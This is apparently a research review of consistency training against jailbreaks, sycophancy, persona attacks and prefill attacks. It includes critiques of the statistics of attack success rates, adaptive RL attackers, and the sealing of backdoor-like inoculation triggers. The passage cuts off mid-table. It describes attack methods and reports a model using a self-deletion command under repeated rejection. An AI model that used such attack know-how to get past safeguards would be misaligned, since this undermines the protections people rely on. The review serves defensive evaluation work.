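If an attack breaks none of 100 behaviours, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3%, because an attack with a true success rate of almost 3% would still fail on all 100 about one time in twenty. For n behaviours without a break, the limit is roughly 3/n, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 behaviours. Han and colleagues report an interval of 0% to 4.4% for zero breaks in 83 behaviours. Their upper limit is higher than the one-sided limit of 3.5% because their interval is two-sided.

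The calculation assumes that the behaviours are a random sample of those the claim is about. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined ten prompts that an earlier jailbreak study had used as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering only one of them would clearly violate the policy. The success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

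An attacker can also try again. At a 1% success rate per independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

and Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that it reaches 98% after 392 attempts. At the upper limit of 2.95% from the previous example, 100 attempts would succeed 95% of the time. So a perfect record over 100 single attempts is compatible with a model that a persistent attacker nearly always breaks.

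The effect of repeated attempts also depends on how success rates vary between behaviours. If an average of 1% comes from one behaviour that always breaks and 99 that never do, repeated attempts gain the attacker nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two Llama 2 chat models by sampling 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 decoding settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of prompts that broke at least once in 49 attempts rose with the sampling temperature, because more prompts then had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Testers should plot success against the number of attempts, because a single-attempt ASR does not measure this difference.

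They should do the same for clean requests. In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests with no jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, though many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Even if consistency training worked perfectly, so that the model treated a wrapped request exactly as it treats the clean one, the model would still comply when an attacker repeated the clean request often enough.

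The judge that grades the replies introduces further error. If a fraction α of attacks really succeed, the expected measured rate is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both break half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on one system, against 76% and 16% on the other. The problem matters for consistency training because training can change the style of refusals, and a judge may grade the new style more or less accurately than the old.

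Testing more prompts also doesn't show how results vary between models. The confidence intervals of Han and colleagues describe variation between test items. Their sycophancy experiment used one model from each of three families, which gives three observations about families. Their jailbreak experiment also used three models, but two belong to the Qwen3 family, so it covers only two families. If a method works on all three families tested, the 95% upper limit on the share of families where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, and even this assumes the three are a random sample. The same problem applies to types of perturbation. Chua and colleagues used 600 questions for most of their biases, which measures each effect fairly precisely, but their evidence about biases in general consists of eight held-out biases.

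### When a failed attack means little

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) states formally that an attack success rate estimates vulnerability only to the family of attacks used in the test. A low rate may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to each pixel most increases the error. Training can cause gradient masking, where the gradient becomes useless to an attacker but the perturbations that fool the model still exist. For example, if a classifier rounds each pixel value before using it, a tiny change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A somewhat larger change still alters the answer. Adversarial logit pairing, a consistency method for images from 2018,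 lost almost all its reported robustness when other researchers ran the attack for more steps.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that reveal a badly working attack:

- Attacks that use only the model's outputs should succeed less often than gradient-based ones, since they have less information. If they succeed more often, the gradients are probably masked.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search had not finished.
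- Allowing larger perturbations should raise the success rate, and with no limit it should reach 100%, because the attacker could simply substitute an image of something else.
- Random noise should do worse than an optimised attack, even with 10,000 or more tries per image.
- The attack should break the undefended model, and a newly invented attack should also break models already known to be weak.

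They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training and advise counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it. If one attack breaks 10% of inputs and another breaks a different 10%, the failure rate is 20%.

For language models, a failed gradient-based attack is weak evidence that a defence works, even if the defence doesn't mask gradients. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) consider such attacks unreliable on prompts because text is discrete and small changes in wording have unpredictable effects. They recommend attacking the text directly with reinforcement learning, search algorithms that mutate promising prompts, and human attackers. These methods bypassed 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. On a subset of the tests, the search algorithm succeeded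 in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a pixel limit, so the attacker's budget is better measured in queries and rounds of refinement. Attackers don't always need a larger budget to break a defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a case in which an attack reached 100% success against a published defence after three modifications to the version used in the original evaluation.

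An attacker who knows the defence can start with its likely weak points, as the evaluations in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) do. Against a model trained with ACT, for example, such an attacker would try a prefill attack early.

### A protocol

The following steps would test a claim such as "training on users' hints and role-play jailbreaks protects this model against misleading context in general".

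1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it. Name the perturbations it covers, the attacker's goals, knowledge and budget, and the smallest effect that counts, such as a BRR ratio below 0.5 for every new type of hint. Assume that the attacker knows the training method.
2. Set aside at least ten types of perturbation that change the untrained model's responses, and do not use them to choose training settings. Even ten successes out of ten would leave an upper limit of 26% on the share of types for which the protection fails.
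3. Train the consistency model, the copy finetuned on its own clean outputs and the copy with plain augmentation, with several runs of each.
4. Test all of these and the untrained model on new questions, new wordings and new types of perturbation, changing one thing at a time. Report each type separately, together with clean accuracy, usable answers, harmless requests with and without wrappers, and general capability.
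5. Optimise an attacker against each model separately, including the controls, and evaluate it on at least 300 behaviours that it did not practise on. With no breaks, the upper limit is then about 1% for the budget used. Increase the budget until success levels off, add human attackers, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model.
6. Repeat the procedure on other model families and count each family once.

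The clearest evidence against transfer would be a BRR that falls for the trained phrases but not for paraphrases of them. Large gains on two types of hint that resemble the training set, with none on the other eight, would also count against the general claim, even if the average looked good. So would gains on new hint types that are no larger than those of the copy of the model finetuned on its own clean outputs.

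For jailbreaks, if ASR falls and the model answers fewer harmless wrapped requests by a similar amount, this would suggest that it has learned to refuse the format. If ASR starts near zero but climbs to the untrained model's level as the attacker's budget grows, the training has made attacks harder without removing the weakness.

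## Does it reduce the effect of misleading cues and wording changes left out of training?

Training a language model to ignore one misleading cue can also reduce the effect of other cues, but the size of the reduction varies widely. In the best-controlled study, from 2024, Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of hint and tested it on eight other biases. Experiments from 2026 cover newer models and more unusual contexts, such as long conversations in which a user rejects every answer. They show strong protection within one kind of context, but the evidence that it transfers to other kinds is weak, partly because some of the published figures contradict each other. In all these experiments, researchers fixed the perturbations in advance rather than optimising them against the trained model.

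### One trained hint and eight other biases

Chua and colleagues took their training questions from three datasets (BIG-Bench Hard, OpenBookQA and ARC) and most of their test questions from four others (LogiQA, MMLU, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag). The table gives the BRR in percentage points before finetuning, after finetuning on clean prompts only (the control), and after BCT. The figures for Are You Sure? and Positional Bias show how often the model changed its answer.

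| Bias | What misleads the model | Before | Control | BCT | BRR ratio after BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer (trained) | The user suggests a wrong answer | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong Few-Shot | A worked example gives the same question with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Are You Sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Squares | A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
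| Distractor Fact | An irrelevant fact mentions one of the options | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | In the examples, good bets always win; in the question, the outcome misleads | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Post Hoc | A wrong answer appears as the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument | The prompt contains flawed reasoning for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Positional Bias | Two texts to be compared swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
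| Average of the eight untrained biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) reduced the biased reasoning rate (BRR) by 86% for the trained hint and by an average of 37% for the untrained biases. Training the control model without perturbed prompts reduced it by 28% and 12%. So about 5 of the 16 percentage points by which BCT lowered the average BRR on untrained biases came from further finetuning on the model's own text, and about 11 came from pairing clean answers with perturbed prompts.

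The ratios vary widely around the average. Four of the eight untrained biases have a ratio below 0.5, and two barely changed. Similarity to the training hints doesn't explain the difference. Post Hoc puts a wrong answer into the conversation, much as the training hints did, yet its ratio is 0.74. Squares has a ratio of 0.41, although it contains only a pattern of symbols and no claim about the answer. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the variation either.

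The paper offers explanations for the two weakest results, Argument bias and Positional Bias. Most of the other biases plausibly work by anchoring the model to a particular answer. A wrong label in a worked example does this, and BCT cut the BRR for that bias from 36 to 10. The Argument bias instead supplies reasoning steps, which the model copies, so a model that has learned to disregard a suggested answer may still reach it by following those steps. With Positional Bias, the model judges which of two responses is better and only their order changes, so the prompt contains no misleading text that the model could learn to ignore.

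For Argument, the control's further finetuning on clean prompts raised the BRR from 67 to 72. The BCT model ended at 59, 13 points below the control, which is the same gap as for Squares. BCT therefore did help against misleading arguments, but it had to offset the harm from the extra finetuning, and the remaining BRR is still the highest in the table. That harm does not explain the result for Positional Bias, where BCT did no better than the control.

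When Chua and colleagues trained with a single wording of the hint instead of 64 paraphrases and a negated version, the average ratio on untrained biases was 0.80 instead of 0.63. A ratio of 0.80 is a 20% reduction, not far above the control's 12%, so most of the protection beyond the control depended on varied wording, even though every version expressed the same kind of suggestion. This fits the worry that a model trained on one phrase learns to react to that phrase.

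BCT on answers without written reasoning also reduced bias when the model later reasoned step by step. The average ratio on untrained biases was 0.70, against 0.62 for BCT with reasoning in the same comparison. The training also reduced errors that a human reviewer would struggle to notice. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave biased reasoning that was logically valid and supported its answer in 27.2% of responses, and BCT lowered this to 15.1%.

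GPT-3.5-Turbo is now an old model, and a later result on a newer one is less encouraging. In a 2026 forum post, *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah describes a BCT run on sycophancy data with Google's Gemma 3 27B. It lowered the average BRR on held-out biases by 5.4 points, to about 0.83 of the untrained model's 30.9. Shah mentions the run only for comparison and gives neither a self-training control nor separate figures for each bias. This result can't show that transfer is weaker on newer models in general, but it does mean the 37% from 2024 is not a safe estimate for them.

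### Adopted personas and reactivated misbehaviour

Gautam and colleagues applied consistency training to four more ways that context changes a model's behaviour. In each case they trained and tested on the same kind of context, so these experiments measure how well protection generalises within each kind.

One of these contexts is a list of biographical facts. Each fact is harmless alone, such as a birthplace, a hobby or a diet, but together they describe a particular person, and a model that reads enough of them may start to answer as that person. With 32 facts about a harmful figure in the prompt, an untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters adopted the identity in 93% of replies. Its average alignment score, on which a judge model rates answers from 0 to 100, fell from 100 to 11. (The main text of the paper names the model as Gemma 3, the appendix as Gemma 2.)

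The training set had only 200 pairs, all with facts about Hitler, plus 200 ordinary instructions. The test covered 24 harmful personas, including Stalin and Darth Vader, and 20 benign ones, such as Marie Curie. After BCT, the model adopted none of them and scored 100 for alignment on every one. Training on facts about Gandhi instead gave the same result, so the model had evidently learned more than just to avoid Hitler's persona.

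The internal methods did less well. The MLP variant also eliminated persona adoption, but it lowered the alignment score on benign personas from 90 to 60. The attention variant reduced adoption of harmful personas from 93% to 49%, and ACT reduced it to 39%. Gautam and colleagues observe that ACT worked best on personas with explicit ideological markers and often failed on personas with mainly biographical markers, such as Attila.

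BCT's perfect score is weaker evidence of transfer than the number of personas suggests, because all four test questions, two about the model's identity and two about its values, were also in the pool of 19 training questions. A model could pass by learning to give its usual answers to questions such as "What is your name?" whatever comes before them. The result shows that the protection extends to new biographical facts, but new questions about identity and values would be needed to show whether the model resists personas in general.

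The experiments on conditional misalignment are a better test of new wordings. Finetuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting limits this damage by adding a system prompt during finetuning that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt. The model then behaves well without the prompt, but restoring or paraphrasing it may bring the bad behaviour back. Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, describe this as a leaky backdoor that BCT can seal.

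For the sealing step, Gautam and colleagues sampled 200 responses from the inoculated model without the prompt, then trained it to give the same responses with the prompt restored. They did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. After finetuning on extreme-sports advice, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the prompt was restored. BCT brought this close to zero, while the same amount of further training on ordinary instructions removed only part of the misalignment.

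They then tried 17 other prompts that were not in the BCT data, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and descriptions of a character that never mention the bad trait. On the models finetuned on extreme-sports advice, no paraphrase or indirect prompt produced more than 3% misaligned answers after BCT. The highest rate was 4% for models finetuned on bad medical advice and 2% for those finetuned on risky financial advice, excluding the most extreme generic prompt, which in effect told the model to be malicious. The control on ordinary instructions makes generic finetuning an unlikely explanation for the main result. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 of protection against new wordings. But the researchers built this trigger into the models, and such a trigger may be easier to remove than a tendency acquired throughout a model's original training.

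### Prefilled replies and repeated rejection

Gautam and colleagues tested prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. These attacks raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. BCT reduced both increases to zero on 50 new pairs of requests and prefills from a different dataset. ACT and the attention variant made little difference to Llama, and ACT raised Gemma's increase to 80 points. This lack of protection was predictable, because a prefill leaves the activations on the prompt unchanged.

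The BCT used here combined consistency training with a small loss on example refusals from a public dataset. The consistency training pulled the model's predictions at each point of the prefill towards those it would make at the start of a fresh reply. Gautam and colleagues don't report a run with the refusals alone, so how much the refusals contributed to the result is unknown.

When a user repeatedly tells a Gemma model that its answer is wrong, the model begins to write replies that resemble distress. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) introduced a test for this behaviour and reduced it with direct preference optimisation on 280 pairs of replies. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the improvement extended to other question types, user tones and conversation lengths.

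Gautam and colleagues lengthened the test to 20 rejections and gave Gemma 3 27B a command it could supposedly use to delete itself. They collected 1,868 conversations that had ended in a frustrated reply. For each one, the training target was the model's reply to the original question alone. Another model sometimes rewrote this reply in a calmer tone. The test used new questions and the same style of neutral rejection.

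BCT reduced the share of highly frustrated replies at the twentieth turn to zero, from 62% on everyday requests and 89% on trick mathematics puzzles in the untrained model. Use of the deletion command fell from 42% to 2% of conversations on everyday requests and from 47% to 0% on puzzles. Finetuning on ordinary instructions raised the rate of highly frustrated replies to 78% on everyday requests but lowered it to 47% on puzzles. ACT and its two variants generally made matters worse, raising the average frustration score on puzzles from 4.5 out of 10 to between 5.3 and 6.1.

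Gautam and colleagues attribute the internal methods' failure to the structure of the conversation. A hint or jailbreak wrapper surrounds a question that also appears in the clean prompt, but twenty rounds of rejected answers have no clean counterpart. BCT avoids this problem because it specifies only the reply. This suggests a practical limit on activation matching, although the preference-training result shows that BCT isn't the only method that works on outputs.

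### From one kind of failure to another

Whether training against jailbreaks protects against hints, or training against frustration protects against jailbreaks, is a harder question. To answer it, Gautam and colleagues took three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B and ran each on all four kinds of test. They report these figures, where lower is meant to be better in every column:

| Training | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Harmful requests (ASR) | Frustration score | Prefill (rise in compliance) |
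|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| MLP variant on hints | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |

BCT on jailbreaks appears to have more than halved sycophancy without lowering the ASR on harmful requests themselves. BCT on frustration seems to have made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, with the ASR rising from 0.49 to 0.87.

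That rise is probably a labelling error. In the appendix on frustration, Gautam and colleagues report the same two figures, 0.49 and 0.87, as refusal rates on the same set of harmful requests, and call the change a gain of 38 points. Shah's earlier account of the experiment also reports that refusals rose from 49% to 87%. The mix-up is easy to miss because the untrained model refused about half of the requests, so its refusal rate and ASR are nearly equal. If 0.87 is the refusal rate, the ASR fell to about 0.13, and training on frustration made the model safer against these requests.

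The error matters because Gautam and colleagues use the supposed rise as the main example for their argument that training backfires when two situations call for opposite corrections, here calm engagement and refusal. Shah had explained the improvement in refusals by arguing that jailbreaks, hints and repeated rejection all push a model away from its default behaviour as an assistant, so training it to keep that behaviour under one kind of pressure helps under the others. Because the same experiment has published explanations for two opposite results, neither explanation can count as a successful prediction.

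Other results are a fairer test of the idea of a shared correction, but they are mixed. Training on jailbreaks lowered the frustration score from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as much as training on frustration did. It should not have helped if calm engagement and refusal were opposites. However, the score may have fallen because the model politely declined to continue, which would also count as calm. Reading the conversations would show whether this happened.

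Two findings support the explanation. On the biases from Chua and colleagues, the frustration-trained model did 14.4 points worse when the prompt contained a misleading argument, though its average BRR hardly changed (30.9 before, 33.0 after). It also became more willing to adopt a persona when the biographical facts came after the question instead of before it, and its average alignment score over five harmful personas fell from 77.8 to 48.0. A habit of engaging cooperatively with whatever the user supplies would do harm in both cases. When the facts came before the question, however, the average rose from 52.6 to 62.5, mostly because of one persona, Hitler. The explanation would have to account for why the position of the same facts reverses the effect.

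The published figures also leave it unclear whether the sycophancy column contains ratios or raw BRRs. The 1.00 for the untrained model suggests ratios, but the 0.04 for the model trained on hints matches the raw BRR of 0.039 that Gautam and colleagues list for it elsewhere. The untrained model's BRR was 0.267, so the ratio should be about 0.15. If the 0.42 for jailbreak training is also a raw BRR, that training made the model more sycophantic.

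The prefill column is uncertain too. Its baseline for Gemma is 0.52. The appendix reports the same figure for Llama-3.1-8B on another set of prompts, where Gemma's was 0.36. The match may be a coincidence, but if Gemma's true baseline was near 0.36, a fall to 0.34 is negligible.

Even with every figure corrected, the table would be weak evidence for general transfer. Gautam and colleagues say in their forum summary that they "cherry-picked" the trained models for it. It covers one base model and has no row for ordinary finetuning. That omission is serious because the frustration experiment included such a control, and ordinary finetuning explained much of the apparent transfer there. Finetuning on ordinary instructions raised refusals of harmful requests from 49% to 65%, about two fifths of the gain after BCT. On a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, it raised the share of answers that resisted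 the hint from 65% to 74%, compared with 71% after BCT. Part of the control's lead over the untrained model came from format, since in one half of the test the untrained model gave no readable answer to 26 of 200 questions, compared with only 3 for the control.

### Two tests that resisted training

Gautam and colleagues name two tests on which no method worked reliably. One, a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, measures how often a model sides with the user's stated views, and 50% means no sycophancy. Five models averaged 90% before training. After consistency training on multiple-choice hints, the average was 78% for BCT, 80% for ACT and 84% for the two variants.

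One model, Gemma 3 27B, lowers BCT's average. Its rate fell from 92% to 46%, while the rate on the other four models stayed between 83% and 93%. The same BCT run reduced Gemma's BRR on held-out hints only from 27 to 18 points, so the model changed most on the test least like its training data. Gautam and colleagues don't explain this.

ACT and its variants almost eliminated the effect of multiple-choice hints on the same models, but left most of the tendency to agree with a user's politics in place, even though this seems similar to accepting a user's answer to an exam question. Training on frustration made political agreement slightly more common, as did finetuning on ordinary instructions.

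The other resistant test is the persona attack with the facts placed after the question. The scores reported for it come from models trained on frustration, none of which were trained to resist personas. The untrained model's alignment score was already 77.8, which left less room for improvement. These scores show that protection from frustration training doesn't extend to this attack, but they don't show that training on personas would fail against it.

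### Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases

Unlike misleading cues, accidental changes in wording don't push the model towards any particular answer. Li and colleagues studied these changes in summarisation, perturbing news articles and biomedical papers in three ways: swapping characters and deleting words, replacing words with synonyms, and paraphrasing the text with another model. They trained only the adapter matrices they added to BART-base, Flan-T5-base and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

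They compared the clean and perturbed summaries with three measures. The performance drop is the relative fall in ROUGE-L, which counts overlap with a reference summary. The semantic distance is one minus a similarity score computed from a language model's representations of the two texts. The edit rate is the share of words that differ. A combined score adds them up:

risk = 0.8 · semantic distance + 0.1 · performance drop + 0.1 · edit rate

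The table sets their segment-level method against SMART, the older consistency method that perturbs word vectors. Lower is better.

| Model and test | SMART | Segment-level method |
|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.182 | 0.197 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| T5, PubMed papers | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| Mistral, PubMed papers | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail, tested on PubMed | 0.333 | 0.194 |
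| BART, trained on XSum, tested on CNN/DailyMail | 0.339 | 0.270 |

Results are mixed when training and test data come from the same source. Li and colleagues highlight an 81% smaller performance drop on CNN/DailyMail, but this is a change from 0.64% to 0.12%, and both are tiny. The tie with SMART on Mistral is doubtful, because putting the published semantic distance, performance drop and edit rate into the formula gives the segment-level method 0.495, which is worse than SMART's score. On T5, the segment-level method's summaries changed much less under perturbation, but their overlap with the reference fell by 32% under typing errors and 16% under synonyms, against 5% and 1% for SMART.

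The segment-level method does better than SMART on articles from a new dataset, which is evidence that it transfers to new texts. A BART model trained with it on news kept its summaries of biomedical papers more stable, and the advantage held when the model was trained on one news dataset and tested on another. The experiments don't test any kind of noise left out of training, so they can't show that a model trained on typing errors, for example, also becomes stable under paraphrase. Li and colleagues also leave for later work a comparison that would separate the effect of the segment loss from that of a second penalty, which keeps the adapter weights small.

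All three measures score whole summaries, so a changed fact can have little effect on the score. The same weakness led Li and colleagues to develop their method. If a typing error in the source makes a model write "malignant" instead of "benign" in a 60-word summary, the edit rate is under 2%, and the semantic distance may also be small. To find out whether the method prevents such errors, someone would have to compare the names, numbers and conclusions in each pair of summaries.

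### Pairs on opposite political topics

Some consistency training pairs two parallel prompts instead of a clean prompt and a perturbed version of it. To reduce political bias, for instance, researchers can pair a request about one party's policy with a matching request about its opponent's. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answering both with symmetrical tone and framing, and equal depth and engagement. In experiments from 2026, this training substantially reduced hidden political bias, including on benchmarks left out of training, and preserved general helpfulness.

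The two replies in such a pair should differ in content, so a method like BCT, which copies the clean answer, would not work. There is also no clean prompt whose answer could serve as the standard of good behaviour. A model could meet the objective by giving equally thin answers to both requests, so the training has to reward helpfulness as well as symmetry. Success on new political benchmarks shows that even-handedness can extend beyond the trained prompts, but it is little evidence of resistance to hints or typing errors, where the model has to keep the same answer.

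## Does it hold against adversarial attacks not seen during finetuning?

Consistency training can hold up well against an attacker that adapts to the trained model, at least when its attacks resemble the jailbreaks used in training. In the best test so far, by Han and colleagues, an attacking model elicited at least 94% of harmful behaviours from models without this training, but no more than one in 83 after on-policy consistency training (OPCT). That test doesn't show whether the protection extends to other kinds of attack. A consistency method for image classifiers with impressive published results in 2018 failed a stronger test four months later, which is a reason for caution.

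### A warning from image classifiers

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained classifiers to give similar logits to a photograph and to an attacked copy of it. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier assigns to the possible labels before it turns them into probabilities. For m images, the loss was

L = J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ d( z(xᵢ), z(x̃ᵢ) )

Here J is the ordinary loss on the correct labels, for both clean and attacked images. z(xᵢ) and z(x̃ᵢ) are the logits on the clean image and its attacked copy, and d measures the distance between them. The second term is a consistency penalty with weight λ, although both sets of logits can change during training.

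The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker had full access to the classifier, could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label. Kannan and colleagues reported that the classifier still labelled 27.9% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

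In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran a longer attack on a classifier that Kannan and colleagues had released. The attack reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. When the attack aimed for any wrong label instead of a chosen one, accuracy was 0.1%. An undefended classifier also scored roughly 0% at this perturbation size, so the defence added almost no robustness.

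The first evaluation was misleading because its attacks stopped too early. These attacks move in small steps, each in the direction that makes the wrong label more likely. Kannan and colleagues used at most 10 steps of at most 2 levels each, so an attack could move a colour value by only 20 levels in total. The permitted range is 32 levels wide (16 in either direction), so an attack that started in the wrong direction had few steps left to correct it. Engstrom and colleagues found that raising the number of steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Their own attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. They also plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier, so an attack following the gradient took longer to succeed, which is a case of gradient masking.

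The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% may also be due to a difference in classifiers, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom's group that unreleased models had produced the original figure. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by running weak and strong attacks on the same released classifier, which Kannan and colleagues had finetuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset. Accuracy was 31.8% under a 10-step attack and 10.0% under an attack with 400 larger steps. It fell to 3.6% when the attack started from 100 random points and kept the most harmful result.

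Mosbach and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy under attack, in per cent. "Pairing" is closest to consistency training, because it uses the correct labels only for clean images and uses attacked images only in the penalty. "Adversarial training" uses labels for an equal mixture of clean and attacked images.

| Dataset | Training | Standard attack | Strongest attack |
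|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Pairing | 96.0 | 88.9 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Pairing | 23.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Pairing | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Both | 26.3 | 13.5 |

Pairing slightly outperformed adversarial training on the two easier datasets and gave almost no protection on the hardest. Adding it to adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised accuracy under attack by 4 points. When all the training images were adversarial, the gain was only 0.2 points, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the method may add some robustness, but far less than claimed, and that a distorted loss surface could explain even that.

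One of the original experiments could have raised suspicion earlier. Kannan and colleagues tested a comparison method that penalised differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, which usually showed different things. It seemed to protect against attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers, even though the penalty involved no attacked images and did not train the classifier to treat an image and its altered copy alike. Kannan and colleagues considered the method promising, but its accuracy on MNIST fell from 62.4% to 4.1% under the strongest attack by Mosbach and colleagues.

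### Attacks of a new type

So far, the attacker had the same permitted perturbations in training and testing and only searched harder in the test. An attacker may also use changes that were not permitted in training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines this case precisely. A threat model N assigns to each input x the set N(x) of versions that the attacker may submit, including x itself. The risk of a model f is its expected loss under the worst of them:

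L_N(f) = E[ max over x′ in N(x) of loss( f(x′), y ) ]

The adversary is unforeseen if the threat model T at test time strictly contains the threat model S assumed in training. Because T includes every attack in S, the model's worst-case loss under T, L_T(f), is at least L_S(f). A result on the trained attacks is therefore a best case for performance under T. Suppose that, after training, role-play jailbreaks break none of a model's behaviours, but random-looking strings appended to the request break 30%. An attacker who can use both breaks 30%, even if the role-play test was thorough.

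In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well defences for image classifiers work against attacks left out of training. Most defences at the time had been tested only against attacks that limit how much pixel values can change. Kang and colleagues built a test suite for ImageNet models, ImageNet-UA, and designed four of its attacks themselves. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This shows that success against one standard attack can be a poor guide to success against others, but a result from 2019 image classifiers doesn't predict how a language model will respond to a new kind of jailbreak.

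### An attacker trained against each language model

Han and colleagues tested bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) and OPCT on three language models. They trained on 100 harmful behaviours and tested on another 100, all from HarmBench, a published collection of harmful requests. Each behaviour came with one jailbreak, which placed the request in a role-play or an invented scenario.

The first test used the fixed jailbreaks for the 100 held-out behaviours. For the second, adaptive test, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker, based on Qwen2.5-7B, against each of the nine combinations of model and defence, including the models without a defence. Each attacker was trained on 15 of the held-out behaviours and evaluated on 83 others. It had up to 40 attempts at each, and a behaviour counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the attack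 success rate (ASR) in per cent, and the adaptive figures come from the paper's appendix.

| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6 | 95 |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2 | 94 |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
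| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 |

BCT and OPCT did about equally well on the fixed jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B resisted all of them after BCT, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 14 of 83 behaviours, compared with none after OPCT. The gpt-oss-20b result is weak evidence about BCT as a defence, because that model could no longer do mathematics or answer science questions after the training.

A behaviour counted as broken only if the reply was fairly useful to the attacker. The judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is and from 1 to 5 for how specific it is. If c and s are these ratings, the score is

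score = (c + s − 2) / 8

or zero if the model refused. Han and colleagues count a score of at least 0.75 as a success. Ratings of 4 and 4 reach it, but 4 and 3 give 0.625 and do not. The judge also reads only the first 400 words of a reply. An ASR of zero is therefore compatible with some partly helpful replies, and with harmful content late in a long one.

### Four accounts of the BCT result

Han and colleagues' paper gives four different accounts of how BCT performed against the adaptive attacker:

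| Part of the paper | Reported result for BCT | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The defence succeeds 87% of the time on average | 13% |
| Introduction | The attacker breaks 87% of behaviours | 87% |
| Results section | ASR of 12% on Qwen3-4B and 4% on Qwen3-8B | 5% |
| Appendix | ASR of 16.9%, 12.0% and 0.0% on the three models | 9.6% |

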